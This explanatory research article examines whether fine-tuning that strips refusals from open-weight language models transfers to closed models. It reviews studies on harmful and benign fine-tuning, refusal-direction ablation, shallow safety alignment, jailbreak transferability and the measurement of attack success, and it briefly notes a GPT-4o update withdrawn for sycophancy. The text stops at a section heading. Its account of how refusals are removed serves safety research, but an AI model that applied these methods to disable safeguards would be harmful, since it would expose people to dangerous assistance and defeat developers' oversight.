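# Do safety weaknesses found by fine-tuning open-weight models carry over to closed models?

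## What would it mean for a safety weakness to transfer from one model to another?

Developers train large language models, which are programs that produce text, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with writing malware or building weapons. Further training can undo this. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change. Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Whether a weakness found in an open-weight model "transfers" to a closed one depends a good deal on the meaning of the word, which people use in at least four ways.

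### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, and training adjusts its weights, often many billions of them, to improve the predictions. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and developers find it hard to remove knowledge afterwards. In safety fine-tuning, which comes later, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it answers dangerous questions with some version of "I can't help with that". Most of the knowledge needed to answer those questions stays in the weights.

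Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the answers in the data, according to Google Cloud's description for customers who want a model to classify or summarise documents in their own way. Harmful fine-tuning is the same process, but it weakens or removes the model's refusals, whether or not anyone intended that.

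Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which takes a lot of hardware when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Suppose W is one of the model's tables of weights, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two smaller tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096). The altered model then uses W + BA in place of W. A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the roughly 16.8 million in W.

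### Who can change what

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, switch off any filter that came with it and share copies. The developer cannot monitor how people use the model or recall the copies. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. They add that OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

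*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls an open-weight model open source only if the developer also releases the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. So even a researcher who has the weights may have to guess how the developer taught the model to refuse.

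An outsider can normally only send text to a closed model and read the text it returns. A fine-tuning service gives slightly more access. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a procedure in which the customer names a closed base model (one sample uses Gemini 3.5 Flash), uploads a file of examples, and chooses the number of passes over the data and an "adapter size", which determines how many parameters the job trains. Google runs the training and returns an address to which the customer can send requests, so the customer can change the model's behaviour without seeing its weights.

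### Measuring a lost refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A person or a program has to judge each response. The simplest method is a program that searches for phrases like "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as a success.

A model can stop refusing questions without giving useful answers. As a harmless example, suppose a developer trained a model to refuse all questions about baking bread, and someone then fine-tuned the refusals away. When asked for a sourdough recipe, the altered model replies that baking is a rewarding craft, that the ingredients should be combined properly, and that the loaf should stay in the oven until it is ready. This answer doesn't contain enough information to bake a loaf.

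The harmfulness score is meant to catch this. It usually comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced. A grading model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not), and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

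score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The bread answer might get 1 out of 5 for being specific, which rescales to 0, and 2 out of 5 for being convincing, which rescales to 0.25, for an overall score of 0.125. An answer with quantities, times and an oven temperature could score 1. If the altered model answered every bread question in the same friendly but vague way, its attack success rate by phrase-matching would be 100%, while its average score would be 0.125.

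Measured gaps between graders are about this large. Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase-matching overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, and the StrongREJECT grader by 0.01. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one set of 150 tests, phrase-matching gave a success rate of 96.0% and a grader following the StrongREJECT criteria gave 2.7%.

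A low score still has two possible causes, because the model may refuse to answer or may not know the answer. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore measure compliance and knowledge separately, then multiply the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. With invented numbers, a small model with 90% compliance and 40% accuracy scores 0.36, while a large model with the same compliance and 80% accuracy scores 0.72. This matters for any argument from small open-weight models to large closed ones, because the same loss of refusals can permit more harm in a more knowledgeable model.

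### Four senses of transfer

A researcher who cannot retrain a closed model can study an open-weight model as a surrogate. What the researcher can learn from it about the closed model depends on the claim being tested.

The narrowest claim is same-input transfer, meaning that a text that gets past one model's refusals also gets past another's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calling an attack "direct" if its makers built it on the system under test and "transfer" if they built it on a different one. Success on one model does not reliably predict success on another. Souly and colleagues found that two variants of one type of input worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B. Both GPT models are closed and the Llama model is open-weight, so the split was between older and newer models rather than between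 open and closed ones. Souly and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the newer models against such inputs. Anyone with an account can easily test for same-input transfer by sending identical inputs to both models and grading the answers in the same way. The tester also sends the plain requests, because a model that answers those had no refusal to get past. This test involves no retraining, so it provides very little evidence about fine-tuning.

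Same-procedure transfer is closer to the question. It means that the training data or recipe that removes one model's refusals also removes another's. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, gives the standard early example. Its researchers trained Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. Both models then answered most harmful requests, including kinds that the examples had not covered. Both are now several generations old. A good test of this kind of transfer measures each model before and after training, using the same requests and grader, and includes a comparison run on harmless data to show how much of the damage any training would have done. A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one because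 the closed model's provider may have rejected part of the data or trained a smaller add-on than the open-weight experiment used.

Two models might also share a weakness even if exploiting it takes different data in each. This may be true of the two models in the Stanford research. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened both models' refusals, though less than harmful examples did, which suggests that refusals in both were easy to disturb. The evidence is limited because the researchers used the same data on both models, and a shared weakness is most interesting when data that works on one model fails on the other. Showing that two models share a weakness requires demonstrating it in each, by whatever method works there, and giving some account of a common cause. The best evidence for a common cause would come from examining the internals of both models, and only the closed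 model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can do that for the closed model.

The most ambitious claim is predictive transfer, which means that a value measured on open-weight models can be used to predict the value on a closed one. This would be the most useful kind of transfer for developers and regulators. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the dangerous capabilities of models with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference grew with model size across the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Someone could extrapolate this trend to predict the difference for a larger closed model, but the study didn't test such predictions because all its models were open-weight. Testing them would require recording a forecast, having someone with access measure the closed model, and repeating this over enough models to learn the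 typical error.

The two numbers would also have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Their analogy is a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The same mistake is easy to make with language models. If a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time on a single try, at least one of 100 independent tries will succeed about 63% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues restrict their analysis to prompting and note that attacks through fine-tuning need a different set-up. The two conditions seem to apply there too.

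A weakness can transfer between two models in one of these senses but not in another. A provider that screens out a known harmful dataset prevents same-procedure transfer but doesn't remove any shared weakness. Two models can also share a weakness even if one needs a hundred times as much data before it appears, in which case figures from one model would be badly misleading about the other.

### The model and the service around it

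Outsiders almost always use a closed model with safeguards around it. Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards into four kinds, which are limiting what dangerous knowledge a model has, training it to refuse, controlling it with things like content filters, and restricting who gets access. The first two are in the model's weights, while the other two are system-level safeguards that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore requires that safeguards trained into an open-weight model survive hostile fine-tuning.

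A customer of a closed model may see harmless output even though the model or one of the service's safeguards has failed. Fine-tuning might remove the model's refusals, leaving the model weak, while the service's output filter still blocks the harmful answers. Or the service's screening of training data might miss a harmful file, but the model might still refuse harmful requests after training on it, so that the weakness is in the screening and not in the model.

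This makes a successful attack through a fine-tuning service stronger evidence about the model than a failed one. If a customer retrains a closed model and gets harmful answers, both the model and every safeguard in the way have failed. The customer learns almost nothing about the model from refusals, because either the model or a safeguard could have caused them. The developer can find out which by testing the retrained weights with the filters off. A weakness in the model still matters when the filters block harmful answers, because filters have gaps and weights can leak.

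Capability rankings have a milder form of the same ambiguity. Mozilla notes that the scores it reports for two leading closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, are for "deployed systems with fallbacks", that is, services.

### How far apart open-weight and closed models are now

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the strongest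 models in existence is probably greater.

Other methods give similar or somewhat larger figures. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The secret tests are arguably the better guide, since nobody can train towards them.

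Few outsiders can retrain closed models, and fewer will soon be able to. Google still tunes some Gemini models for customers, but OpenAI will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027. Researchers can therefore freely modify an open-weight model that matches the best closed models of three months ago in general ability, but they can do very little with today's best closed models. Models with equal ability may not have had equal safety training. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 score about the same on Raschka's index, but the index doesn't measure how easily either could be trained to stop refusing harmful requests.

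## Why does a little fine-tuning remove a model's refusals?

Removing a model's refusals can take only a handful of training updates. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Closed models probably share this weakness if it is caused by something most developers do, but if the cause is specific to Llama 2, the result is little evidence about them.

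### The opening words of an answer

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Qi and colleagues compared these probabilities in two versions of the same model: the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the aligned model, which has had safety fine-tuning as well. They took harmful requests with ready-made harmful answers and measured, at each position k in the answer, how differently the two versions would continue from there. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

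D(k) = Σ p_aligned(w) × log[p_aligned(w) / p_base(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. The divergence is zero where the two versions give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Step". If the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 at the first position and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.2. If the two models give "I" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55 twenty tokens later, the divergence there is about 0.005.

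In the Llama-2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Safety fine-tuning had changed how the models began an answer, but had hardly changed how they would continue a harmful one. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They also tested base models and found that starting the answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Both models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety fine-tuning only had to teach them to start one.

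Researchers have suggested a few reasons why safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it scores the model's own answers, and once those all open with a refusal, it has nothing further to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence the prediction of every later one, so the weights behind them get more of the training signal.

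*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. Training moves the weights in proportion to a gradient, and the gradient is small wherever the model already predicts the right token with confidence. If the base model gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). With ε at 0.0002 that factor is 0.02, so training on the later words of a refusal barely changes the model. However, the probabilities the paper describes in real base models are around 0.5, where the factor is 1 and the bound doesn't show that the gradient is small. The paper's measurements support the general tendency for confidence to rise sharply after the first few tokens more than they support the theorem.

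Shallowness also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, on average across three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

Shallow alignment would explain the six updates. An aligned model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so training on such answers produces the largest gradients there and changes the opening fastest.

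### A direction for refusal

A second line of research examines a model's activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer produces for each token. A direction is a fixed pattern across such a list, which can be strongly or weakly present. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer many more harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous".

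Removing the direction barely affected most other abilities. Without it, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% instead of 79.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 90.8% instead of 91.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores on TruthfulQA fell a little more, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

This experiment involved no fine-tuning, but it shows that refusal can depend on something small and separable, so a little training could plausibly disturb it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted in three models during ordinary training on instructions, mostly early on, although it presents the connection to lost safety as a guess.

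Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, with a shared core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews research that found families of directions that can control refusal. It also describes evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

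### Harmful requests still register as harmful

That separation allows a direct test of whether a fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or distinguishes them as well as before but refuses less often. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. They trained probes on each original model, which are simple classifiers that predict from the model's activations whether a request is harmful. They then applied these probes to the fine-tuned versions without retraining them.

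At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before fine-tuning in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. A few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk. Its median was 38% of the original size in the 84 versions whose compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, and 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those that a model complied with had moved furthest.

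Some change at that position is normal, because the model computes the first token of its answer there and fine-tuning trains it on answers. For comparison, Cao and colleagues also probed for an unrelated property, the length of the request. That probe lost separation too, but its decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure a breakdown of routing, meaning that the model still represents the harm but the representation no longer leads to a refusal. They gave two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until neither complied with any request on their main test. Then they fine-tuned the models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers.

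| Model | Attack success rate before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | MMLU before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama + 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
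| Qwen + 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen + 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

Refusals came back just as easily. Training on ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%. Even without retraining, starting each answer with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model that had received 10,000 safety examples. Ten examples seem far too few to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model had presumably kept that ability.

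Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the model's last layers, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they copied the final layer's activations from the intact model into the fine-tuned one, 96.9% of the preference for refusing returned. But the final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so copying its activations would restore the output no matter where the damage started. Cao and colleagues could already see the change by the middle layers in five of their eight models.

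### Why other abilities survive

Some of these models lost general ability along with their refusals. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the Llama models' MMLU scores by 14 to 16 points, and after 5,000 examples they scored around 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen is a clearer example of refusals being removed with little loss of ability, because its MMLU score fell by 3 to 5 points while its attack success rate rose by 56 points or more.

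To compare refusal with another recently trained skill, Guo and colleagues also taught both models to answer science questions and then fine-tuned them on the same 100 harmless examples. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen, much smaller drops than they found for refusal. So late training alone doesn't explain why refusal is fragile.

Fine-tuning probably removes refusals more easily than knowledge because refusing is a choice between two ways of starting an answer. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the internal signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher. A modest shift in the balance between the two can turn a refusal into a full answer. Knowledge about chemistry or French grammar doesn't depend on a single choice like this, and there is no particular reason to expect a model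 to lose it while learning to answer more readily.

### Why harmless data can do this

Qi and colleagues again trace the effect to the opening words of a response. Aligned models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many task datasets go straight to the answer. Training on those datasets therefore produces large corrections at the first few tokens, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. The early rise in attack success is consistent with this explanation. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, its attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

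They also ran something close to a test of this idea by making the first ten updates smaller. This cut the final rate on the dialogue data from 23.4% to 3.8%, but made almost no difference on the 100 harmful examples (88.9% without the change and 89.4% with it). Large early updates thus seem to cause most of the damage from harmless data, at least in this model, but they don't explain the damage from harmful data.

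The opening words are a poor predictor of which harmless datasets are risky. Cao and colleagues found that Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its LoRA runs on their seven main models, and two other instruction datasets did so in 18 and 15 of 21. Maths problems and medical exam questions almost never did, even though maths solutions also start without pleasantries. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. The same dataset can also affect models differently, as with the dialogue data that took Llama-2-7B-Chat to 23.4% but left Gemma at 2.0%.

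Another hypothesis is that the damage comes from a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with those of safety training. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Fine-tuning on these examples still raised the Llama models' attack success rates to between 53% and 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Conflicting gradients therefore often make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it.

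### Drift through the weights

A third kind of explanation looks at how the weights change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets out the puzzle it starts from. Suppose safety depends on only a few directions in the space of all the weights. A random update in a space of n dimensions puts, on average, d/n of its squared length into any given d of them. With 100 sensitive dimensions out of 8 billion, that is one part in 80 million, so training on an unrelated task should miss them.

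Their answer is that the path of training curves. The first updates may avoid the sensitive directions, but the shape of the loss surface bends later ones towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in those directions grows with at least the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that distance:

damage ∝ (t²)² = t⁴

Doubling the training time would then multiply the early damage by about 16. The proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly optimised for safety and that the new task bends the path in this way, but it does not establish how often real training meets these conditions.

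Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such a path in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They defined a "danger" direction, from the original weights towards those of a copy trained on harmful data, and a "safety" direction, towards those of a copy with extra safety training. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 harmless examples, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety one. An automatic safety rating fell from about 5 to 4 over much of this movement, then dropped below 1. The weights of two Llama models moved in the same way, although one of the models lost safety more evenly on one dataset.

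Wang and colleagues use this to calculate a risk score for each training example, based on how much further the example alone would push the weights towards danger than towards safety. To test the score, they ranked harmless examples by it and fine-tuned separate models on groups of 1,000. With Qwen3-8B and the Dolly dataset, the attack success rate was 71.3% for the riskiest group, then 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% for progressively safer groups. The rate didn't fall steadily when they ranked the same examples by how safe the text looked to an automatic grader. Someone screening training data by reading it would therefore miss much of the risk.

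The ranking also carried over between open-weight models. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B put the groups in the right order for Qwen3-32B, from 28.9% down to 2.0%, and for Llama-3.1-8B, from 79.6% down to 28.0%. The amounts carried over less well. The group ranked safest by Qwen3-8B's scores left Llama at 28.0%, while the group ranked safest by Llama's own scores left it at 4.7%.

### Setting the explanations against each other

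Forgetting is the easiest explanation to reject. If fine-tuning erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, Cao and colleagues' probes would have failed at the end of the request, and ten examples wouldn't have been enough to restore refusals. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

Shallow alignment explains well why fine-tuning on harmless data removes refusals, but it only partly explains the effect of harmful data. Qi and colleagues deepened the alignment of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it to return to a refusal even after a harmful start. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogues, the retrained model had an attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate was still 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that some harmful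 fine-tuning gets past defences that protect only the opening tokens.

The refusal direction helps explain why removing refusals breaks so little else, but by itself it doesn't explain why harmless training would disturb it. It fits with shallow alignment better than the separate papers suggest, and the two accounts may well describe the same weakness, one in the activations and the other in the text. Cao and colleagues saw harmful requests drift at the position where the model computes the first word of its answer, and Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in the same stretch of tokens.

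The geometric accounts differ on how sensitive an aligned model's safety is to small weight changes before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues assume it is highly sensitive to changes in certain weights. Guo and colleagues measured that sensitivity and found that safety training had lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. I would treat these measurements with caution because they come from gradients on refusals, which shrink when a model is already likely to refuse and grow when it isn't. Part of the change may therefore only reflect that the model refused more after safety training and less after fine-tuning.

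Drift explains why the damage accumulates and why some examples cause more of it than others. But Wang and colleagues built the danger direction from a model trained on harmful data, so movement along it is partly just another description of the loss of safety. In their experiments, safety declined slowly and then collapsed, whereas in the Llama-2 results most of the damage came within ten updates. The learning rate may account for this difference. Wang and colleagues chose a low one to get smooth paths, and Qi and colleagues found that gentler early updates prevented most of the abrupt damage from harmless data.

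### Predictions for a closed model

The claims about closed models in this part are predictions, because none of these measurements were taken inside one. Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for proprietary or larger models.

If a closed model's developer used standard safety fine-tuning, shallow alignment predicts that the model will diverge sharply from its base model over the first few tokens of an answer and only slightly afterwards. A few updates on harmful data should then be enough to remove its refusals. If the developer trained refusals to hold deeper into an answer, fine-tuning on harmless data should weaken them little, but harmful data should still weaken them a lot. The developer could measure the divergence in an afternoon, but an outsider would need the weights of both models.

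If the refusal-direction explanation also holds for closed models, one direction, or a small family of them, controls most of a closed model's refusals, and removing it would leave the model's other abilities largely intact. This would be worrying if the model were very capable.

If the routing explanation is right, a fine-tuned closed model should still recognize harmful requests, so a probe that the developer fitted before fine-tuning should still work at the end of the request. A few safety examples should also restore refusals. If the fine-tuning service trains a small add-on, as LoRA does, 100 harmless examples should do much less damage than the 60% to 86% that full fine-tuning caused in the purpose-aligned Llama models. This protection should weaken with more data, since the Llama models reached 31% to 59% with LoRA and 5,000 examples.

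If drift explains the loss of refusals, risk scores from an open-weight model should rank groups of harmless training data in roughly the right order for a closed model, but should be poor predictors of how much each group weakens its refusals. A customer could test this through a fine-tuning service, provided the service's filters didn't obscure the result.

All these predictions are less certain for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Cao and colleagues switched reasoning off in their Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, the choice to refuse might come anywhere in several pages of text, and the first word of the answer might matter much less.

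## Why might a weakness found in one model appear in another?

All the predictions about closed models depend on the assumption that models from different developers can fail in the same way. This isn't obvious, because their weights differ, and a pattern of activations that controls refusal in one model may do nothing in another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why some weaknesses carry over anyway. It distinguishes changes to a model's input, which can be applied to any model, from changes to its representation (the activations it computes from the input).

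### Two networks that compute the same thing

Their argument starts with a very simple network. It turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), which is the representation, and then turns that list into a single output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here w is a list of H weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The output could measure, for example, how strongly a model tends to comply with a request.

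Now suppose a twin network holds the same information in a different internal code. Q is an H-by-H table of numbers that translates between the two codes, Q⁻¹ reverses the translation, and Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. The twin's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, so its output is:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input. If someone changes an input x by a small amount d, both outputs become w · φ(x + d), so the change harms both equally.

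A change to the representation, however, can affect the two models differently. Adding a list of numbers δ to the original's representation raises its output by w · δ. Adding the same δ to the twin's representation raises its output by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). These are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that Q happens to leave w unchanged.

The most damaging δ of a given size for the original model points along w. If Q is a rotation, for example, the effect of this δ on the twin is cos θ times its effect on the original, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. At 60 degrees half the effect carries over, at 90 degrees none does, and beyond 90 degrees δ has the opposite effect on the twin.

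With thousands of dimensions, a random rotation nearly always leaves w and Qw close to perpendicular. Gupta and colleagues show that the average size of the transferred effect, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)) of the original. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have 4,096 dimensions, so the transferred effect averages about 1.2% of the original, and it has the wrong sign half the time.

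The chance of a large effect carrying over falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is already below three in a billion. The average size falls more slowly, with the square root of the number of dimensions, so going from 4,096 to 16,384 would only halve it. Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially, but that is true only of the chance of a large effect.

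Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a random rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. This makes rotation a reasonable first approximation, but it doesn't show that the rotation is random.

### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Small image changes that fooled some of the classifiers fooled the others about as often, or slightly less. Changes to internal activations mostly worked only on the classifiers they were designed for, though changes at the first layer sometimes carried over a little, possibly because the classifiers' representations hadn't diverged much by that layer.

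For language models, they used soft prompts, which enter a model as strings of numbers that needn't correspond to any words. They tuned soft prompts on each of eight open-weight models and tried them on other models with the same number of dimensions, but the prompts rarely made those models' answers more harmful. This is weaker evidence than the image result, because the soft prompts worked erratically even on the models they were tuned on, and the comparison with ordinary text relies on an older study by other researchers.

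The theory began with a puzzle about vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 such models and tuned images to defeat their refusals. Every image worked on the models it was tuned on, but almost none worked on any other model, even after tuning on eight models at once. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports the same problem for models that process pictures and text together from the start.

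Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures behave like internal changes in vision-language models, because a component called an adapter converts each picture into numbers in the language model's internal space, and does so differently in different models. If so, text should transfer between models better than pictures do, and it did. Text tuned on two of 16 models worked on the other 14 at rates from 0% to 100%, and there was some sign that it transferred better between models built on the same language model.

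A picture is an ordinary input, so reclassifying it as an internal change just because it failed to transfer would be circular. Gupta and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring the adapters' outputs, where they found that no two models represented the same pictures similarly. They have no such measurements for the fusion models, so their explanation there is a conjecture.

### Measuring how alike two models are

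In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether similar models fail on the same text. They used 20 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which make 380 pairs if each direction counts separately. Each model answered every one of the 10,329 inputs ten times. The inputs were the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, each presented in 33 ways, and the benchmark's own grader scored the answers. An input's strength on a model is the average score of the ten answers, and the input succeeds if at least one of them scores 0.5 or higher.

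To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest. G₁ and G₂ are the resulting sets of neighbour links in two models, and the similarity is the number of links found in both sets divided by the number found in either:

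similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

If two models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 0.43, because they share 60 of the 140 distinct neighbours. Scores above 0.5 were rare.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well an input's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Strength was always a good predictor when the two models were very similar. When they were dissimilar, it was sometimes good and sometimes poor, so a low similarity score is little help in predicting whether a weakness will transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llama models from successive releases.

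The prediction is about the order of the inputs, not how many succeed. The inputs' strength on one model could perfectly predict their order on another even if ten times as many succeeded on the first. Outsiders also can't compute the similarity for a closed model because they don't have its activations.

Rotating all of a model's activations does not affect this measure, because the distances between them stay the same. By Gupta and colleagues' argument, it is therefore a sensible predictor for text inputs but a poor one for changes made directly to activations.

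Angell and colleagues also found that training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more similar and more likely to fail on the same inputs, so distillation can create shared weaknesses.

### Prompts often fail on other models

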